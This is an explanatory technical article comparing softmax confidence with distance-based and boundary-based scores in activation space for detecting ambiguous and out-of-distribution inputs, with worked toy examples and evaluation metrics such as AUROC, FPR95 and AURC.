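# Distance and class-boundary proximity in activation space as measures of a deep network's uncertainty, compared with softmax probability

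## What softmax probabilities and activations say about uncertainty

A neural-network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as images of handwritten digits into the digits 0 to 9. Along with its answer, it outputs a probability for every class, and engineers commonly use the largest of these to judge how far to trust the answer. A function called softmax computes the probabilities in the network's last step. One step earlier, the network produces a longer list of numbers that describes the input. This list can also indicate that the answer is unreliable, if it lies far from the lists that the training examples produced or about midway between the lists typical of two classes.

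A usable warning that a network may be wrong matters most where an error has serious consequences. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) give the example of a medical classifier that confidently diagnoses difficult cases that a doctor should review.

### From an image to a probability

An image enters the network as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and hands the resulting list to the next layer. The list that comes out of the layer just before the output is the activation, written *z*. The output layer holds one weight vector *w* per class. Multiplying *w* and *z* entry by entry and summing gives that class's raw score, its logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, and Pearce,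 Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, write the step for *K* classes as

$$\sigma(z)_i = \frac{\exp(w_i^\top z)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j^\top z)}.$$

Real activations have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how softmax works. Suppose a toy classifier distinguishes only the digits 1, 7 and 0, with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A slightly untidy 1 produces the activation (3, 1), so its logits are 3, 1 and −4. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.02, which add up to 22.82 before rounding. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 88%, 12% and about 0.1%.

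Softmax confidence is then 88%. Some researchers prefer the entropy of all the probabilities, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum (ln 3, about 1.10, for three classes) when all classes are equally likely. Here it is 0.37. The two measures usually give similar assessments of uncertainty.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the exponential grows so fast, modest gaps produce lopsided probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of about 95%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, and an ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these".

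### Two reasons for doubt

The class centroid of the 1s is the average of the network's activations over all training images of a 1. In the toy classifier, the centroids are (4, 0) for the 1s, (0, 4) for the 7s and (−3, −3) for the 0s. Pearce and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty with a digit between a 1 and a 7, and with a picture of clothing fed to a digit classifier. Here the clothing is a shoe, and the table includes two possible positions for it because nothing in training determined where a shoe should land.

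| Input | Activation | Probability of 1, 7, 0 | Distance to nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untidy 1 | (3, 1) | 88%, 12%, 0% | 1.4 |
| Digit between 1 and 7 | (2, 2) | 50%, 50%, 0% | 2.8 |
| Shoe, first case | (9, 6) | 95%, 5%, 0% | 7.8 |
| Shoe, second case | (0, 0) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 4.0 |

The in-between digit is an ambiguous input. Its uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from the data. People labelling such digits would disagree, and collecting more examples would not resolve the disagreement. The shoe is an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input. Its uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from a lack of training data and would shrink if labelled shoes were added to the training set. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* and add that aleatoric uncertainty only makes sense for familiar inputs, so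 it is meaningless to ask how evenly a shoe divides between 1 and 7.

In the first case the shoe gets a higher softmax confidence than the genuine 1, although it lies more than five times as far from any centroid. A distance score, which measures how far an activation lies from the training activations, easily detects it. In the second case softmax confidence does drop, but only a little further than it does for an ambiguous digit, so the two look alike. Pearce and colleagues show more generally that softmax confidence flags an unfamiliar input only if its activation falls closer to a decision boundary (the line where two classes tie) than nearly all the training data. In that sense, softmax confidence is already a boundary score. A score based on the density of training activations requires only that the input's activation fall outside the clusters.

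Distance can also mislead, because an activation midway between two centroids is some way from both. A score that measures only distance can therefore confuse a scrawled digit with a shoe, a complaint Mukhoti and colleagues make about one earlier method. The shoe could also land in a third place, (3, 1), exactly where the untidy 1 is. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap. No score computed from the final activation alone can separate two inputs that share it. How often this happens in real networks is an empirical question, and much of the dispute between softmax and distance depends on the answer.

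### Three tasks

Papers on "uncertainty" test at least three different abilities: detecting unfamiliar inputs, predicting which of the classifier's answers are wrong, and calibration. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right.

Mistakes and unfamiliar inputs coincide less often than one might expect. A network can misclassify a badly written 7 as a 1 even though the input is familiar. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier of apes and bears that meets apes of a breed missing from its training set. Those images are unfamiliar in a sense, yet "ape" is still the right answer. Jaeger and colleagues also point out that the usual tests for unfamiliar inputs reward a score for accepting any image from the original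 dataset, even images that the classifier gets wrong.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) show the conflict on real networks. They trained the same architecture twice on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, which alters the training images. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate. It was also better at identifying handwritten digits as foreign to its training data, but its softmax confidence was worse at separating its mistakes from its correct predictions, so neither network was better at detecting both kinds of failure.

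Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard definition of calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure miscalibration, they sort predictions into bins by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

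### Measuring a score

The first two tasks need a measure of ranking. Imagine that a digit classifier processes four digits and four photographs of shoes, with these softmax confidences:

- digits: 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60
- shoes: 0.92, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen digit scores higher than a randomly chosen shoe. The digit scores higher in thirteen of the sixteen possible pairs, so AUROC is 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

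FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar inputs. With only four digits, that means accepting all of them, so the threshold drops to 0.60. Two of the four shoes also pass, which makes FPR95 50%. The same scores look fairly good by AUROC but poor by FPR95 because a single scruffy digit lowered the threshold. AUROC averages over such cases, but a system that must accept nearly all its legitimate inputs has to use the lower threshold.

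AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, suits the prediction of mistakes. The curve tracks the error rate as the classifier accepts only its most confident answer, then its top two, and so on until it accepts them all. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the arithmetic mean of these error rates. If the classifier got one of the four digits wrong, and the wrong answer is the one with confidence 0.60, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.06. If the wrong answer is the one with confidence 0.99, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.52. Rejecting answers in random order would give an AURC of 0.25 on average, which is the classifier's plain error rate.

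Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a method that changes training can change which mistakes there are to detect. The drawback is that AURC gives very confident errors a lot of weight. In the toy example, moving the wrong answer from first place to second cuts AURC from 0.52 to 0.27, while moving it from third to fourth cuts it only from 0.15 to 0.06. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises this weighting as excessive and proposes a modified version, AUGRC. AURC is still widely used, and Li and colleagues extend it to mixed data by counting every accepted unfamiliar input as an error.

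### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well the largest softmax probability alone indicates a network's uncertainty. Their digit classifier, small even for its time, had three layers of 256 units. It was trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and misclassified 1.69% of the test images. They compared its confidence on test digits with its confidence on various images from outside MNIST, and its confidence in right answers with its confidence in wrong ones.

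| What the score had to pick out | AUROC | Mean confidence on these inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own wrong answers | 97% | 86% |
| Handwritten characters from other alphabets | 96% | 86% |
| Letters in printed typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| Black-and-white photographs | 95% | 87% |
| Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |

Judged by AUROC, softmax confidence is a useful detector throughout, but its average values are far too high. The network labelled random static as a digit with an average confidence of 91%, and its wrong answers averaged 86%.

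Both can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing each of the eight confidences *p* in the worked example with 0.9 + 0.1*p* raises the lowest shoe from 0.40 to 0.94 and the highest digit from 0.99 to 0.999. The order stays the same, so AUROC is still 81% and FPR95 still 50%, but the network now classifies every shoe as a digit with at least 94% confidence. Something similar presumably happened with the static. An AUROC of 90% means that the real digit scored higher than the noise in about nine of ten random pairings, so most digits must have had confidences in the narrow range between the noise's and 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high confidence to the exponential in softmax, which makes near-even probabilities rare even for inputs where they would be appropriate.

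A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. This happens if it assigns 75% confidence to every digit and is right three times in four. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that calibration and ranking are independent, and that rejecting doubtful cases requires only the ranking. One can choose a cut-off on held-out data, say at the value that filters out the lowest 20% of scores, without treating the scores as probabilities. That argument seems right, but a cut-off chosen on familiar data determines only how many familiar inputs are accepted, not how many unfamiliar ones, such as images of shoes.

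*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same split in much newer systems. On classification and question-answering tasks, language models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, but their calibration error was high.

The ranking was not reliable everywhere, even in 2016. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave weblogs to a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, AUROC fell to 61%, with a mean confidence of 93%. They note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text, and unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones are the hard cases.

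The method has lasted as a baseline. Within a year, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported beating it by a large margin, yet *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called it "nontrivial to surpass". A textbook from July 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*, rates it a useful baseline but an insufficient safety mechanism.

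Hendrycks and Gimpel expected a network's internal layers to provide better signals of uncertainty than its softmax probabilities. They added a module to a digit classifier that used its internal layers and a reconstruction of the input, and the average AUROC for detecting foreign images rose from 93% to 100%. The module was trained on artificially distorted digits, which gave it some advantage in the comparison. For later work, they suggested a simpler method that needs no such module, based on the idea that an input may be unfamiliar if it lies abnormally far from other examples of its predicted class.

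## How distance and boundary scores are calculated

Hendrycks and Gimpel left open how to measure whether an input lies abnormally far from other examples. Later researchers have measured distance to class centroids, to individual training examples and through fitted probability densities, and have built boundary scores from the same quantities. The formulas are similar but flag different inputs.

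### Five test activations

The differences are visible in a small classifier with two classes, A and B, whose activations consist of three numbers. The output layer takes the first number as the logit for A and the second as the logit for B, and ignores the third.

Each class has six training activations, arranged in three pairs around the centroid. Class A's centroid is (4, 0, 0), and its pairs lie 1.73 to either side of it along the first number, 1.73 along the second and 0.87 along the third. Class B has the same pattern around (0, 4, 0). Within a class, the three numbers therefore have variances of 1, 1 and 0.25 and are uncorrelated.

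| Point | Activation | What it represents | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 0, 0) | A typical member of A | 0.982 |
| Q | (2, 2, 0) | An ambiguous input midway between A and B | 0.5 |
| R | (12, 0, 0) | An unfamiliar input with three times the usual signal for A | 0.999994 |
| S | (4, 0, 9) | An unfamiliar input with an extreme third number | 0.982 |
| T | (0, 0, 0) | An unfamiliar input that activates nothing | 0.5 |

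Low softmax confidence marks Q and T as uncertain, but not R or S. S has the same confidence as P because the output layer doesn't use the only number in which they differ. In real networks, an activation can move in many directions without changing any logit. If an activation of 512 numbers feeds 10 logits, at least 502 independent directions have this property.

### Distance scores

The table gives seven distance scores for each of the five points. A larger value means the point is farther away, except for log density in the last row, where a lower value means it is farther away.

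| Distance score | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, nearest centroid | 0 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 0 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.9 | 8.0 | 24.0 | −0.9 | 8.0 |
| Length-normalised Mahalanobis | 0.2 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 8.2 | undefined |
| Fourth-nearest neighbour | 1.7 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| Fourth-nearest neighbour, normalised | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | undefined |
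| Log density of a Gaussian mixture | −2.8 | −6.1 | −34.8 | −164.8 | −10.1 |

The simplest score is the straight-line distance from an activation *z* to the nearest class centroid:

$$d(z) = \min_c \lVert z-\mu_c\rVert .$$

Computing the centroids μ takes one pass over the training set. Scoring an input then takes about as much computation as running the output layer. In the example, a cut-off of 3.5 would reject R, S and T and keep P and Q.

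Euclidean distance treats one unit the same in every direction, even if the training activations vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance instead:

$$M_c(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

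To get the covariance matrix Σ, one subtracts each class's centroid from that class's training activations, then averages the products of these deviations over all *N* activations. The score is the smallest *M* over all classes. In the example, the third number has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the 9 units between S and A count as 18. The other four points keep their Euclidean distances because they deviate only in directions with a variance of 1.

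Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations. Suppose two numbers each have a variance of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An input that is 2 above the mean in both has a squared distance of 4.2, but one that is 2 above the mean in one and 2 below it in the other has a squared distance of 80. The squared Euclidean distance is 8 for both.

Lee and colleagues justified the choice by a link to softmax. Suppose each class's activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and all classes share one covariance matrix. The log density of class *c* is then

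$$-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\text{constant}.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the densities are converted into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in *z* and have the form of an ordinary softmax layer. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) gives the weights and biases. The Mahalanobis distance keeps the cancelled term, which is the one that grows as an activation moves away from all the training data.

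A softmax layer can also fit classes that are not Gaussian, so a good fit does not show that the activations are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues claim only that they "might" be. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real activations and found that they were not normally distributed within classes. A Mahalanobis score can still rank inputs usefully when the activations are not Gaussian, but a cut-off calculated from Gaussian theory is no longer justified.

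Σ is difficult to estimate when there are few examples per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with 512 numbers per activation, a separate matrix for each class would not be invertible. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives this shortage of examples as the reason for sharing one matrix across classes. Even the shared matrix often lacks full rank, as *Igeood* (2022) points out, so methods usually use a pseudo-inverse.

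However, a pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to any direction in which the training activations never vary. If every training activation in the example had a third number of exactly zero, S would be at distance 0 from A, even though its third number would be more abnormal than before. Adding a small constant to every variance avoids this. With a constant of 0.01, S would be 90 units from A.

The method that Lee and colleagues published adds two steps to the plain distance. It shifts each pixel of the input slightly in the direction that raises the confidence score, which tends to raise the score of familiar inputs more. It also calculates a distance at every layer and sums them with learned weights. In one test of a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the plain distance rejected 55% of unfamiliar images when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. With both additions, the figure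 was 96%. "Mahalanobis" in a table of results can therefore refer to quite different detectors.

#### Relative and length-normalised forms

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts how unusual an input is for the training data as a whole. It requires one more Gaussian, fitted to all training activations regardless of class, and the squared distance *M*₀² from that Gaussian's mean:

$$\min_c\left[M_c(z)^2-M_0(z)^2\right].$$

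A deviation in a direction where all classes look alike adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels. This is useful if familiar inputs often vary in that direction for harmless reasons, such as a change in lighting. In the example, however, the extreme third number is the only sign that S is unfamiliar. It adds 324 to both terms, so S gets the same score as P. Here the relative score depends only on an activation's position along the line through the two centroids, so Q and T also get equal scores.

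Length normalisation divides each activation by its length before the score is calculated, so only direction matters. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes a version called Mahalanobis++, which estimates the centroids and covariance from the normalised activations and then applies the usual formula. R points the same way as P, so the two become identical, while S stands out clearly. T has no direction, so software has to treat it as a special case.

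Losing R may matter less in practice than the example suggests. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that familiar inputs typically lie farther from the overall training mean than unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar activations would then resemble T more often than R, and including raw length would add confusion to a distance score. Length still carries information, though. NCI, one of the detectors they tested, measures how well an activation's direction matches the predicted class's weight vector and adds a separate term for length.

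### Neighbours and fitted densities

A centroid is a poor summary of a class with an irregular shape. If a class forms a ring, its centroid lies in the empty middle, where a distance score would be lowest. Measuring distances to individual training examples avoids the problem. Sun and colleagues store the length-normalised activation of every training example, normalise the new activation, sort the stored ones by distance and take the *k*-th:

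$$r_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert .$$

With *k* = 1, a single stray or mislabelled training example could make an otherwise empty region look familiar. Larger values of *k* guard against this. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and used *k* = 50 for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and *k* = 200 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

The cut-off depends only on familiar data. The procedure in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) calculates the *k*-th neighbour distance for every reference example and sorts the distances. With 1,000 examples, a cut-off at the 950th distance rejects 5% of them.

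Without normalisation, the neighbour distance gives the ambiguous point Q a different kind of score than a centroid distance does. Q scores 2.0, only slightly more than the typical point P at 1.7, because training examples from both classes lie nearby. T scores 4.1. A neighbour distance can therefore give ambiguous inputs low scores, as long as the region between the classes contains training data.

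The main drawback of storing individual activations is the memory required. In *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, Ramalho and Miranda (2019) needed 5 GB to store 1.2 million activations of 1,536 numbers each for the ImageNet collection of photographs. By comparison, a thousand centroids and one covariance matrix of the same width contain about 3.9 million numbers and take up roughly 16 MB.

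An exhaustive search over Ramalho and Miranda's collection would take about 1.8 billion multiplications per input. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) reduced the search in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* by keeping only 5% of the stored data, which did not hurt performance. They also cite approximate searches that find 99% of the true neighbours 10 to 100 times faster. Using both methods, they estimate at most 5 million operations per input for a million stored images with 1,000 numbers each, fewer than many networks need for one pass.

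A fitted density stands between these approaches. A Gaussian mixture gives each class a share π of the training data, a centroid and usually its own covariance matrix, and adds up the results:

$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

Mukhoti and colleagues use such a density to detect unfamiliar inputs and softmax entropy to detect ambiguous ones. Because the formula sums over classes, A and B both contribute to Q's density, which makes Q look slightly more familiar than its distance from either class would suggest. The effect is small, since doubling the density raises its logarithm by only 0.7, compared with the difference of 32 between R and P. Separate covariance matrices can fit classes with different shapes, but for a thousand classes they need a thousand times the memory of a shared matrix and enough examples to estimate each one.

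### Boundary scores

In the next table, high values indicate uncertainty for the ratio of centroid distances and surprise adequacy, while low values indicate uncertainty for the other scores. The neighbour scores use the four nearest training examples and divide ties evenly between the classes.

| Boundary score | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of centroid distances | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1 |
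| Trust Score | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 0.19 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 1.74 | 0.71 |
| Mandelbaum and Weinshall's score | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neighbours labelled A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Distance to the decision hyperplane | 2.8 | 0 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| fDBD | 1.0 | undefined | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0 |

The ratio of centroid distances is the distance to the nearest centroid divided by the distance to the second-nearest. It is 0 on a centroid and 1 when the two distances are equal. Although it is a boundary score, it also approaches 1 as an activation moves far from all the centroids, because its distances to any two of them become nearly equal. S, for example, scores 0.85 although it is no closer to the boundary than P. A high ratio can therefore mean either ambiguity or unfamiliarity.

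Trust Score replaces the centroids with training examples and turns the fraction upside down. It divides the distance to the nearest example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class, after discarding the most isolated training examples:

$$\text{Trust}(z)=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}.$$

P scores 5.3, while S scores 1.2, which is hard to distinguish from the ambiguous Q's score of 1.0. Calculating each score requires a nearest-neighbour search in each class.

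Distance-based surprise adequacy, a measure from software testing, changes one of the two distances. It finds the nearest training activation *a* of the predicted class and then the activation *b* of another class that lies closest to *a*, not to the new input:

$$\text{DSA}(z)=\frac{\lVert z-a\rVert}{\lVert a-b\rVert}.$$

The denominator now depends only on training data, so it does not change as the input moves away, and the score can grow without limit. Of the five points, S has the highest score and R the second highest. Surprise adequacy behaves much like a distance score here, even though it refers to a second class. Because *b* depends only on *a*, software can compute *b* once for each training example and store the result.

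Mandelbaum and Weinshall's score is a weighted vote among the *k* nearest neighbours, where closer neighbours count for more:

$$D(z)=\frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j=\hat y}e^{-\lVert z-z_j\rVert}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{-\lVert z-z_j\rVert}}.$$

The numerator includes only neighbours that share the predicted label ŷ. Mandelbaum and Weinshall call the ratio a "Distance score" and relate it to the local density of training points, but it wouldn't change if every neighbour were 100 units farther away, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor. R and S get the maximum score of 1 because all their neighbours are labelled A, no matter how far away they are.

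The score depends on the scale of the activations. A neighbour at distance 20 has about twenty times the weight of one at distance 23, so a few neighbours can largely determine the score. Mandelbaum and Weinshall tried dividing by the average distance, but that made the results worse. They had more success with changes to training, including a loss that pulls activations of the same class together and pushes different classes apart up to a set margin.

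Ramalho and Miranda also use an unweighted count of the neighbours that have the predicted label. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors extends the count to several layers. At each layer, it finds the *k* nearest training examples and counts those whose labels differ from a candidate class, then adds these counts across layers. It uses a set of held-out familiar examples to measure how much disagreement is normal.

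Suppose that an unfamiliar input has four neighbours in each of three layers, and that three of them have labels other than A in an early layer, two in a middle layer and none in the last, for a total of 5. If only 2% of the held-out examples have 5 or more neighbours whose labels differ from their own, the input's "credibility" as an A is 2%. The last layer alone would not have revealed this disagreement, because all four neighbours there are labelled A. The method requires storing the training set and searching for neighbours in every layer.

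The distance to the decision hyperplane needs no training examples at all. The boundary between the predicted class *m* and another class *k* is the set of activations where their logits tie, and the distance to it is the gap between the logits divided by a constant:

$$D_k(z)=\frac{\lvert (w_m-w_k)^\top z+(b_m-b_k)\rvert}{\lVert w_m-w_k\rVert}.$$

Here *b* is a fixed number added to each logit, which is zero in the example. This distance shares softmax's weakness, since R appears safer than P and S appears just as safe. The fast decision boundary detector, fDBD, averages the distances over all other classes and divides by the activation's distance from the overall training mean:

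$$\text{fDBD}(z)=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq m}\frac{D_k(z)}{\lVert z-\mu_{\text{train}}\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the distance to the training mean reduces S's score to 0.30, because S is 2.8 from the boundary, like P, but 9.4 from the mean. R's score drops only to 0.83, because most of its displacement from the mean is also away from the boundary. Q is on the boundary and coincides with the training mean, so its score is zero divided by zero, while any other point on the boundary scores 0.

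Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe fDBD as unaffected by an activation's length. More exactly, moving an activation directly away from the training mean leaves the score unchanged if the mean lies on the boundary, as it does here. The point (22, −18, 0) scores a perfect 1.0, although it is 25 units from the nearest centroid.

The averaging also weakens fDBD as a test for ambiguity when there are many classes. With two classes, a typical activation scores 1 and every point on the boundary except the training mean scores 0. In a version of the example with 100 classes, each with its own direction and a logit of 4 for typical members, a typical activation scores 0.71. An activation midway between two centroids scores 0.50, because only one of the 99 boundaries is at distance zero. Taking the smallest *D* instead of the average would give this activation a score of 0.

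### Scores that combine logits with geometry

Some detectors use the size of the logits, which softmax discards. The simplest score is the maximum logit. Another, the energy score, is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits, with the sign chosen so that high values mean confidence. It is 4.0 for P, 2.7 for Q and 0.7 for T, so unlike softmax it separates the ambiguous Q from T, which activates nothing. But it rises to 12 for R, and S again scores the same as P.

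ViM (virtual-logit matching) addresses the case of S. It finds the directions that contain most of the variation in the training activations and measures how far an input's activations lie outside them. It then scales this distance and uses it as the logit of an extra "none of these" class. In the example, S lies 9 units from the plane of the first two numbers, while the training data lie an average of 0.29 units from it.

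NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a factor that depends on how closely the input's direction matches those of its nearest, most confident training examples. R has the same direction as P, so it gets the same factor and its score is three times P's. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier identify this sensitivity to long activations as one of the method's main weaknesses.

Ramalho and Miranda use a second, small neural network to combine three inputs: the activations of the nearest neighbours, whether those neighbours' labels match the prediction, and the softmax probability. The second network learns to predict the mistakes the first network makes on its own training data, so it needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

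### Sorting inputs into certain, uncertain and outlier

We can sort all five points in the example by using a distance to reject R, S and T, then softmax confidence to separate Q from P. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (Soni, Shah and Moore, 2020) proposes a rule of this type that uses only distances to label each input as certain, uncertain between two known classes, or an outlier.

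They collect activations from across the network into one long vector, which for the image classifier VGG16 has 13,614 entries. A full covariance matrix of that size would contain 185 million numbers. Soni and colleagues therefore ignore correlations and keep only the mean and variance of each entry in each class, which one pass over the training set supplies:

$$d_j(z)=\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{(z_i-\mu_{j,i})^2}{\sigma_{j,i}^2}}.$$

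Meegahapola, Subramaniam and colleagues (2019), in *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)*, had already measured how many standard deviations each neuron was from its usual value for a class. Their printed formula averages these deviations without squaring them, so a neuron far above its usual value can cancel one far below. Soni and colleagues square the deviations, which prevents this. Ignoring correlations, however, would give both of the correlated deviations described earlier a squared distance of 8, instead of 4.2 and 80.

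The rule takes the two most probable classes and proceeds in two steps:

1. It adds the two class means and the two sets of variances to form a "joint" distribution and measures the input's squared distance from it. As printed, the rule declares the input an outlier if this squared distance is *at most* df + √(2·df), where df is the number of entries in the vector.
2. If the input is not an outlier, the rule compares its distances to the two classes. It labels the input uncertain if they are within *k*% of each other and certain otherwise. Soni and colleagues choose *k* by experiment.

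The inequality in the first step appears to be reversed, because it classifies inputs near the joint mean as outliers and distant ones as normal. This is probably a misprint, since the surrounding text describes outliers as points outside the distribution. The five points can be used to test both versions. The vector has three entries, which makes the cut-off 5.4, and *k* is set to 5.

| Point | Intended label | Squared joint distance | Rule as printed | Inequality reversed |
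|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Certain | 8 | Certain | Outlier |
| Q | Uncertain | 4 | Outlier | Uncertain |
| R | Outlier | 40 | Certain | Outlier |
| S | Outlier | 170 | Uncertain | Outlier |
| T | Outlier | 16 | Uncertain | Outlier |

As printed, the rule labels only P correctly. Reversing the inequality corrects the other four labels but mislabels P, which lies exactly on a class centroid, as an outlier.

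Adding the means causes this. When two independent Gaussian variables are added, their means and variances add too, as Soni and colleagues say. But the result describes the sum of one activation from each class, not activations that belong to one class or lie between the two. In the example, the summed mean is (4, 4, 0), while the midpoint between the centroids is (2, 2, 0).

The result also depends on where the origin of the activation space is. Suppose all activations are shifted so that the midpoint between A and B becomes the origin. Their means then sum to zero, so the sum equals the midpoint. P's squared joint distance falls to 4, and the corrected rule accepts P. With many classes, no single shift can put the origin at the midpoint of every pair.

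Using the distance to the nearer class in the first step would avoid the problem. For three independent Gaussian numbers, 99% of squared distances are below 11.3. The squared distances here are 0 for P, 8 for Q, 16 for T, 64 for R and 324 for S, so a cut-off of 11.3 rejects R, S and T. The second step then labels P certain and Q uncertain. Real activations are not Gaussian, so it is safer to set the cut-off using held-out familiar inputs, as with neighbour distances. This fix also works only if the classes lie close together. If A and B were twice as far apart, Q's squared distance would be 32, and the rule would reject it as an outlier.

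Soni and colleagues report that their method labelled 86% of 10,000 random-noise images as outliers. The printed inequality would probably not produce that result, so their code presumably used the opposite one. They also do not report what share of ordinary test images received the same label, which makes the 86% hard to interpret. If the squared distances followed the assumed distribution, a cut-off one standard deviation above the mean would reject about 16% of genuine examples.

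To test the "uncertain" label, they altered images just enough to make the network's top prediction wrong, and their method separated these from the originals better than softmax did. When they rotated a handwritten 1 until the network classified it as a 7 with 99% confidence, the method labelled it uncertain between 7 and 4. They also covered images with increasing amounts of speckled noise. With 20% noise on CIFAR-10, the area under their confidence curve was 81%, compared with 71% for softmax. They count their score's slower decline as robustness, but a measure of uncertainty should arguably show less confidence as noise hides the image.

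## What can be proved about softmax and distance

In the five-point example, softmax confidence was low only for the two points on the boundary between A and B. This does not depend on the numbers chosen, because with two classes, softmax confidence is the distance to the decision boundary on a different scale.

### Softmax confidence as a distance

With two classes, the probability of the predicted class depends only on the gap between the two logits. That gap equals the distance to the boundary, *D*, multiplied by the length of the difference between the weight vectors. Softmax confidence is therefore

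$$p_{\max}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\lVert w_A-w_B\rVert\,D)}.$$

In the example, the difference between the weight vectors is (1, −1, 0), which has length 1.41. P lies 2.83 from the boundary, so the product of length and distance is 4, and the formula gives P's confidence of 0.982. The length is the same for every input, so *D* and softmax confidence rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC.

The one practical difference comes from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. Pearce and colleagues note that the resulting ties can make the ranking worse, whereas *D* still separates the inputs.

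With more classes, confidence depends on the distance *D*ₖ to the boundary with every other class *k*, where *m* is the predicted class:

$$p_{\max}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq m}\exp(-\lVert w_m-w_k\rVert\,D_k)}.$$

The distance to the nearest boundary then determines only a range for the confidence. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) calculates this range for a vision transformer, an image classifier with 768 numbers per activation. Any input at least 3 units from every boundary has a confidence of at least 60%, and any input at least 5.07 units away has a confidence of at least 90%. An input within 0.42 units of a boundary has a confidence of at most 60%.

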